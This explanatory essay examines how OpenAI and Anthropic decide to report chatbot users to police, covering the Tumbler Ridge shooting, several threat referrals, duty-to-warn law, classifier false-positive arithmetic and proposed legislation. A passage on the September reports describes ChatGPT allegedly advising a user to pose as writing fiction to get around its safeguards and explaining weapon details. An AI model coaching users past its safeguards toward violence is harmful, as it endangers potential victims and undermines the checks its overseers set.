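In June 2025, OpenAI staff read the conversations of a user who would later kill eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. They closed her account but did not report her to the police. OpenAI has since widened its criteria for reporting users to the police on its own initiative, and Anthropic has reported several Claude users.

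### A ban without a referral

Over several days in June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI flagged the account for "furtherance of violent activities" (The Independent, *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*). O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that human reviewers then had to decide whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to refer her to the police. They found a breach and banned the account. But they "did not identify credible and imminent planning", which OpenAI required for a referral.

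About a dozen OpenAI employees discussed the conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarizes Wall Street Journal reporting. Some saw signs of possible real violence and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, but management decided against it.

The monitoring had worked up to this point. The software picked out one account among hundreds of millions, and people read it closely enough to argue about it. Any failure in June lay in the rule for acting on what they had read, or in the managers' judgment in applying it. The ban did not keep Van Rootselaar off ChatGPT, because she used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public.

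On February 10, 2026, she killed her mother and stepbrother, then five students and an educational assistant at a school, and then herself, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*. The attack wounded at least 25 other people. OpenAI then contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the federal police force, and later told them about her second account.

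Nobody can know whether a report in June would have prevented the attack. Officers might have interviewed a teenager who had committed no crime and then closed the file. But they could have checked whether she had access to guns and whether anyone else had complained about her, which OpenAI could not do.

The law probably let the company decide whether to report the user to the police. Canada's private-sector privacy act allows a business to disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security. That exception is hard to apply when the business has concluded that the danger is not imminent, though a separate exception for suspected crimes might have covered a report.

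### What OpenAI changed

Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's representatives to Ottawa in late February. Justice Minister Sean Fraser told them to make changes quickly or the government would impose them. Two days after the meeting, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had already revised its criteria "several months ago" with the help of mental health, behavioral and law enforcement experts. A user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company would consider a referral. Under the new criteria, she wrote, OpenAI would report the account it had banned in June.

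If her dates are right, OpenAI adopted the looser criteria before the shooting but did not apply them to cases it had already closed. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, noticed this gap. On March 5, he asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to have the company re-examine every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to send it to the RCMP, according to *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026). Solomon said Altman told him these reassessments were already under way. OpenAI also agreed to include Canadian privacy, mental health and police experts in its reviews of high-risk Canadian cases, according to Engadget's *Canadian government says OpenAI will take further steps to strengthen safety protocols* (2026).

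Reopening old cases is sensible where the user described something like what Van Rootselaar described, but it is harder to justify for a whole year of flags. Someone who typed a violent fantasy eleven months ago and has since hurt nobody is probably less dangerous than they seemed when flagged, and a police visit would shock them. The request also gives the company a reason to keep flagged conversations longer, since it can't reassess what it has deleted.

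In April, Altman wrote in a letter to the town's newspaper that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the authorities. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient".

OpenAI had first explained its practice to the public in OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published two months after the ban. It described the practice again in April 2026, a few days after the apology:

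| | August 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others" | "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others" |
| Consequence | OpenAI "may refer it to law enforcement" | "we notify law enforcement" |
| Details of the plan | Not mentioned | The user need not state a target, means or timing |
| Who decides | A small team trained on the company's rules | Trained reviewers, with outside experts on difficult cases |
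| Danger to the user alone | No referral to police, for privacy reasons | Crisis resources, and sometimes a message to a teenager's parents |

The most important change is from "may refer", which leaves the company a choice, to "we notify", which describes what it will do. "Risk" is also broader than "threat", since a person can be a risk without threatening anyone. The word "credible" is probably not a new condition, as a spokeswoman used it to explain the decision of June 2025.

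The April text still includes the word "imminent", but the word has become hard to interpret. Van Rootselaar attacked eight months after the ban, and OpenAI now says that it would refer her account. A user reading the text could not tell whether her conversations contained signs of urgency that the reviewers missed, or whether the company now reports people whose plans are not imminent in the ordinary sense.

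The man who told a chatbot that his former landlord "will be sorry" probably would not have been referred to the police in August 2025. By April 2026, this was less clear. He had named a target and asked for an address, and the fact that he hadn't mentioned a weapon or a date was no longer decisive. It is also unclear from the published criteria whether the police would receive his remark about undeclared wages.

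When OpenAI announced in August 2025 that it might report users, Al-Sibai wrote in Futurism that people were "incensed" that the company was scanning their conversations for the police. Six months later, critics instead complained that OpenAI had not called the police.

### The conversations reported in September

In September 2026, the American magazine Mother Jones published what it said were Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT. The chatbot reportedly described vividly how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom, and advised her to present her questions as fiction to get around its safeguards. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said she was shocked, according to The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026). The magazine did not disclose its sources, so outsiders can't check how complete the conversations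 are.

More details followed in November. *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026) quotes the chatbot's advice that she could still be "twisted" if she was "clever about it". *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) describes an allegation that ChatGPT also explained how to assemble and use 3D-printed weapon accessories in the months before the attack. If that timing is right, some of this may have happened on the second account, after OpenAI had decided that she should not be using its product.

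These reports change what people can blame OpenAI for. Until September, critics mainly accused it of knowing about a danger and staying silent. If the published conversations are genuine, its chatbot also helped her plan, and the company could have prevented that without telling the police anything. A chatbot that refused to discuss weapons with her would have protected both her privacy and other people's safety.

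### Anthropic's reports in San Francisco

Anthropic reported threats against its staff and offices to the San Francisco police at least nine times in 2026. Five of the threats came from conversations with Claude or the company's customer support service, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026), which draws on police records that the San Francisco Standard reviewed. In all five cases, Anthropic gave the police identifying information, such as names, email addresses, phone numbers and billing addresses.

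In June, a man in Oklahoma who wanted a refund and couldn't reach a human wrote in a support chat that he would come to the office with his pistol. An Anthropic security employee ran a background check, found a history of violent crime and told the police that the threat was credible, though the company has no office in Oklahoma. The man, who still uses Claude, later confirmed that he had written the message and said Anthropic "did what it was supposed to do".

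On July 29, another user told Claude that they would bring explosives to the San Francisco headquarters that afternoon. Claude replied with a suicide helpline and the emergency number. No attack took place that afternoon, and Anthropic reported the threat the next day. The analyst who spoke to the police did not think the threat was credible and pointed out that the offices were closed that week.

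In August, a user wrote that he had bought a semiautomatic rifle and had Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights". The user later told a reporter that he had been joking and was embarrassed. The employee who reported him wanted a record of the threat and was not worried about his own safety.

Anthropic therefore reported some threats that its own staff doubted, while OpenAI had not reported conversations that alarmed some of its employees. The intended victims also differed, because Anthropic was reporting threats against itself. Any business would call the police about a bomb threat, and a company that ignored one and lost an employee would be rightly condemned. Still, it would be difficult to defend a lower threshold for reporting threats against the company than for reporting threats against strangers. The conflict of interest resembles Microsoft's when it searched a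 blogger's mailbox for its stolen software.

In the Oklahoma case, Anthropic told the police about the man and let him keep his account, whereas in the Tumbler Ridge case OpenAI closed an account and told nobody. Anthropic's choice is defensible. The man was angry about a refund and might have become angrier if he had also lost the service, and the police were better placed than a software company to judge whether he would travel to California.

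### The arrests in Florida and Israel

At 5:10 a.m. on September 26, 2026, a 30-year-old woman in Lee County, Florida, wrote to Claude that she was going to "shoot up" the sheriff's office. Just after 1 a.m. the next day, she added that she had a new gun and that this was a last chance. The times come from the arrest report, as described in *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’* (Dellinger, 2026).

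Anthropic's software flagged the messages, and a team of reviewers read them and contacted law enforcement. Deputies arrested her at home without incident, and prosecutors had filed a felony charge by September 30, four days after the first message. She faces up to 15 years in prison. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the court scheduled her arraignment for November 2.

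The sheriff said she had told investigators that she uses AI like a "diary". That could matter legally, because the Florida statute punishes a written threat of a mass shooting only if the writer sends or posts it in a way that lets another person view it. Someone who writes the same words in a paper notebook and shows them to nobody has probably not committed this crime. Her lawyer could argue that a chatbot is closer to a notebook than to a letter. Prosecutors could answer that Anthropic's terms tell users that staff may read flagged conversations, so another person could view her words, and one did. If a court agreed, the provider's monitoring would help satisfy an element of the offense as well as provide evidence of it.

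The Israeli case involved a more specific plan. A 41-year-old man in Katzrin, in the Golan Heights, was in a dispute with his wife over their divorce and property. He told Claude that he would load a gun and kill her unless it explained how he could deprive her of her freedom without bloodshed, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli man indicted after asking AI chatbot how to kill wife* and Zman Israel's commentary *Your chatbot is actually the regulator's collaborator* (2026). *The plot to murder his wife was exposed after he told the AI* (Kraus, 2026) also quotes him boasting that no police force would recognize the death as murder.

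He then asked the chatbot to delete the conversation. The warning still reached the Israeli police through an international crime-fighting body, according to Williams (2026) in *He writes "I'll load the gun and kill her"*. Police arrested him, and prosecutors indicted him at the end of November in the magistrates' court in Kiryat Shmona.

Williams credits Claude itself with raising the alarm, but a human team made the decision in the Florida case. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, objects that Anthropic has published no threshold for these referrals. The company's privacy policy allows disclosure to prevent "serious harm to any person or to property", while its page on government requests describes an emergency involving imminent physical harm or death. The Katzrin messages meet both standards because they named a victim and a weapon and gave an ultimatum.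 A threat to smash the landlord's windows might meet only the privacy policy's standard.

These arrests are not good evidence of how accurate the referrals are. Reporters learn about a referral when it leads to an arrest, or when they obtain police records, as the San Francisco Standard did. If police questioned a novelist because of a referral and found no threat, the public would probably never hear of it. One referral is a confirmed success, because the Florida man whose threats OpenAI reported to the FBI pleaded guilty. According to reporting so far, the Lee County and Katzrin defendants have not been convicted.

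### Whether knowing about a danger creates a duty

OpenAI also faces lawsuits in California over Tumbler Ridge. A plaintiff who says the company should have warned somebody must overcome the basic rule of American law that people usually have no duty to protect a stranger from someone else. The best-known exception comes from California.

In 1969, Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. Officers held him briefly and let him go after deciding that he was rational. The psychologist's superior ordered that no one take further steps. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her two months later.

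In Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California (1976), the California Supreme Court allowed Tarasoff's parents to sue the therapists. It held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect the victim if they conclude, or should conclude by the standards of their profession, that a patient seriously threatens another person. The duty came from the special relationship between therapist and patient. The court wrote of confidentiality that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins". It refused to impose the same duty on the campus police because they had no such relationship with Poddar or Tarasoff.

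The argument for extending this to an AI company is fairly strong on the facts. Some users confide in a chatbot as they would in a therapist. OpenAI's reviewers read the conversations specifically to judge whether someone was dangerous, and the company now employs mental health experts to help them. The company may also be the only one that knows of the danger, and calling the police is a small burden compared with a death.

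But a therapist meets the patient, asks questions and is trained to interpret the answers, while a reviewer at OpenAI reads a text by a stranger who may be writing a story. OpenAI also has no professional standard that a jury could use to decide what the reviewer should have concluded. Even in *Tarasoff*, one judge would have limited the duty to therapists who had actually decided that the patient was dangerous. OpenAI's managers decided that Van Rootselaar was not, so under that narrower rule they would have had no duty to warn.

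Later California law is narrower still. In 1980, the state's supreme court rejected a claim against a county that had released a young offender who had threatened to kill an unnamed child in his neighborhood. The court found that there was no identifiable victim to warn. Under a 1985 statute, therapists are generally liable for failing to protect someone only if the patient has told them of a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable person. Descriptions of gun violence with no named target would probably not meet that test. But the landlord is identifiable, so a therapist who heard a real threat against him would have to act.

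A plaintiff could argue instead that OpenAI took on the job of protecting the public when it set up its reviews, and did it carelessly. American courts sometimes hold people responsible for a rescue they have begun, but usually only if their carelessness made things worse or others relied on their help, and nobody in Tumbler Ridge knew that OpenAI was reading the conversations. If the September reports are accurate, the more promising claim is that ChatGPT helped to plan the attack. That claim concerns what the product did, so it doesn't require a duty to report.

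Canadian law offers a closer comparison on the meaning of "imminent". In Smith v. Jones (1999), a man accused of assaulting a prostitute in Vancouver had told a psychiatrist hired by his own lawyer about a plan to kill others. The Supreme Court of Canada let the psychiatrist disclose it despite lawyer-client privilege. The judges considered how clear, serious and imminent the danger was, but said that a sufficiently clear and serious threat doesn't always need a time limit. OpenAI's revised criteria are close to this approach. The ruling permits disclosure but does not require it.

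### How a good classifier flags mostly harmless people

Even an accurate classifier makes many mistakes when used to find something rare. Suppose that a billion people use a chatbot in a year and one in a million of them is planning serious violence. Suppose also that the classifier flags 99% of the people planning violence and 0.1% of everyone else. These numbers are invented, and they probably overstate the classifier's accuracy.

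There are 1,000 dangerous users, of whom the software flags 990 and misses 10. The other 999,999,000 people are harmless, but 0.1% of them is 999,999 people. The chance that a flagged user is dangerous is therefore

990 / (990 + 999,999) ≈ 0.001

or about one in a thousand. Reporting every flag to the police would send them to about a million harmless people in order to reach 990 dangerous ones.

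Human reviewers can improve this greatly. Suppose they correctly pass on 95% of the dangerous users they see and wrongly pass on 1% of the harmless ones:

| Stage | Dangerous users | Harmless users | Share who are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,000 | 999,999,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Flagged by software | 990 | 999,999 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Reported after review | About 940 | About 10,000 | About 1 in 12 |

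At ten minutes a case, the reviews would take about 167,000 hours, or the work of some 93 full-time employees, which a large AI company can afford. The more serious problem is that the company would report 10,000 harmless people, some of whom may be in distress when armed officers arrive.

The result is less alarming for any one police force. A country with 20 million users would receive about 19 correct reports and 200 mistaken ones a year. Most police forces would accept one real plan for every dozen reports if they could check them discreetly, for example by talking to a relative first. A report would justify asking questions but not making an arrest.

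The example also assumes that the software makes one decision per person, but providers check individual conversations. If each user had 1,000 conversations a year, and each harmless one had an independent 0.1% chance of a flag, the software would flag about 63% of harmless users at least once. In practice, mistakes would cluster among crime writers, historians and people who joke about violence, so the software would flag a smaller share of harmless users but flag those people repeatedly. However, some messages, such as the Katzrin ultimatum, are much stronger evidence than an average flag and would deserve a report even if the classifier that flagged them was usually wrong.

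The company also can't take back a mistaken report to the police, whereas it can reverse a mistaken ban. OpenAI was therefore right in principle to set a higher threshold for a referral than for a ban, but its June 2025 decision is open to criticism for where it set that threshold.

### Users who stop confiding and companies that stop looking

Dissenting in *Tarasoff*, Justice William Clark warned that patients would stop telling therapists about violent thoughts if they expected to be reported, and so would lose the treatment that might have prevented the violence. Some evidence supports this. The economist Griffin Edwards compared American states in 2014 and estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn had raised homicides by about 5%. States that adopt such laws may differ in other ways, so one study can't settle the question, but his estimate is a good reason not to assume that mandatory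 reporting saves lives.

The argument is weaker for a chatbot. A therapist can treat a violent patient, while a chatbot that talks someone through a violent fantasy may be doing harm, as one allegedly did in Tumbler Ridge. If a man who plans to kill his wife stops telling Claude about it, society loses a chance to catch him, but he isn't giving up a treatment that clearly worked. Harmless users have more to lose, because people frightened by their own thoughts may have told nobody else. The woman in Florida apparently thought of Claude as a private place to write.

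OpenAI relied on this reasoning in 2025 when it decided not to report users who might harm only themselves. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) points out that the law would require a human therapist to report such a danger. In May 2026, OpenAI introduced a gentler alternative, described in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). An adult user can nominate a friend or relative, whom the company may notify if its software and reviewers detect signs of a crisis. Because the user chooses the recipient beforehand, the disclosure is much easier to reconcile with confidentiality, but it would be of little use if the user were planning to kill that person.

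A duty that depends on what a company knows also gives the company a reason to know less. If OpenAI can be sued over what its reviewers read, its lawyers may prefer that the reviewers read fewer conversations or none. The existing duty to report child sexual abuse material has the same weakness. Encrypted systems in which business customers keep their own text give companies a defensible technical reason for not knowing what users write.

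A duty based on what the company *should* have known has the opposite effect. It would make scanning everything and reporting anything doubtful the safest policy, because a company that reports too much rarely faces consequences for it. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, fears this outcome more. He argues that a low legal threshold would encourage surveillance, and that similar rules would soon reach emails, text messages and stored documents. He thinks courts and governments should judge OpenAI by whether it had a sound process and followed it.

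His first point is persuasive, but the second excuses the company too easily. A company can follow its process and still have a bad threshold for reporting, and OpenAI's revision suggests it came to think its own threshold was bad. In BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, the privacy advocate Sharon Polsky asks how far companies "should be compelled to work on behalf of the state". Requiring companies to report only specific, serious dangers that a reviewer has recognized would address her concern better than requiring them to search for dangers. Companies would also have less reason to report defensively, though some would still be tempted to stop looking.

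### Bill C-34 and American law

Eby called for a national threshold in February, arguing that companies could be held accountable only under "a consistent standard across the country". The federal government's main proposal is Bill C-34, its digital safety bill. After the September reports, Prime Minister Mark Carney said Parliament would address AI safety that fall, but he did not make clear whether he meant the existing bill or a separate one (Karadeglija, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026). Sharma separately asked Ottawa to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026).

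The effect of any duty to notify the police under Bill C-34 would depend mostly on how much a company must know or suspect before the duty applies. Europe offers two models. The German duty to report planned crimes requires credible knowledge, and OpenAI could have argued that it had none about Van Rootselaar. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires only a suspicion. Under that standard, the employees who urged OpenAI to call the police would have been important witnesses, and the company would have had to explain why their suspicion should not count as its own.

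A Canadian law would also have to specify who receives the report and what it contains. A single national contact would help a foreign company that doesn't know which local police force to call, and O'Leary promised in February to set up direct contacts with the Canadian police. To work as a use restriction, the law should let the company send only the messages relevant to the danger, and bar the police from using anything else they learn from the report. The tax agency would then not learn about the undeclared wages. Without that rule, a law meant to prevent shootings would also let police use the reports to investigate ordinary crimes.

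American federal law does not generally require AI companies to report threats of violence. The emergency exception allows them to do so, and the reports that are compulsory concern the sexual exploitation of children. In 2020, Senators Joe Manchin and John Cornyn proposed a much broader duty in the See Something, Say Something Online Act, which Congress did not pass. The bill would have required online services to report suspicious messages about serious crimes to the Justice Department or risk losing their protection from lawsuits over what users write. It covered serious drug crimes as well as violence and terrorism, so it would have produced many reports that had nothing to do with saving lives.

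States have so far focused on danger to the user. A California law in force since January 2026 requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to a crisis service. From July 2027, companies must report each year how often they made such referrals. New York has a similar law. Neither law requires companies to tell the police, and a company can comply without revealing who the user is.

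The annual count is worth copying. Geist wants AI companies to publish their criteria for contacting the police and the number of times they do so, which they could do without reducing users' privacy. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 28 emergency requests from governments in the first half of 2026, along with 146 requests for content and 620 for other data. Those figures cover only requests from officials. Anthropic's report for the second half of 2025 lists no emergency requests, and it leaves out Anthropic's own referrals, as Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026) notes in a passage from Tom's Hardware. A useful count would also include what the police found, because if ten of a hundred referrals uncovered real plans, that would justify a very different threshold for referral than if none did.
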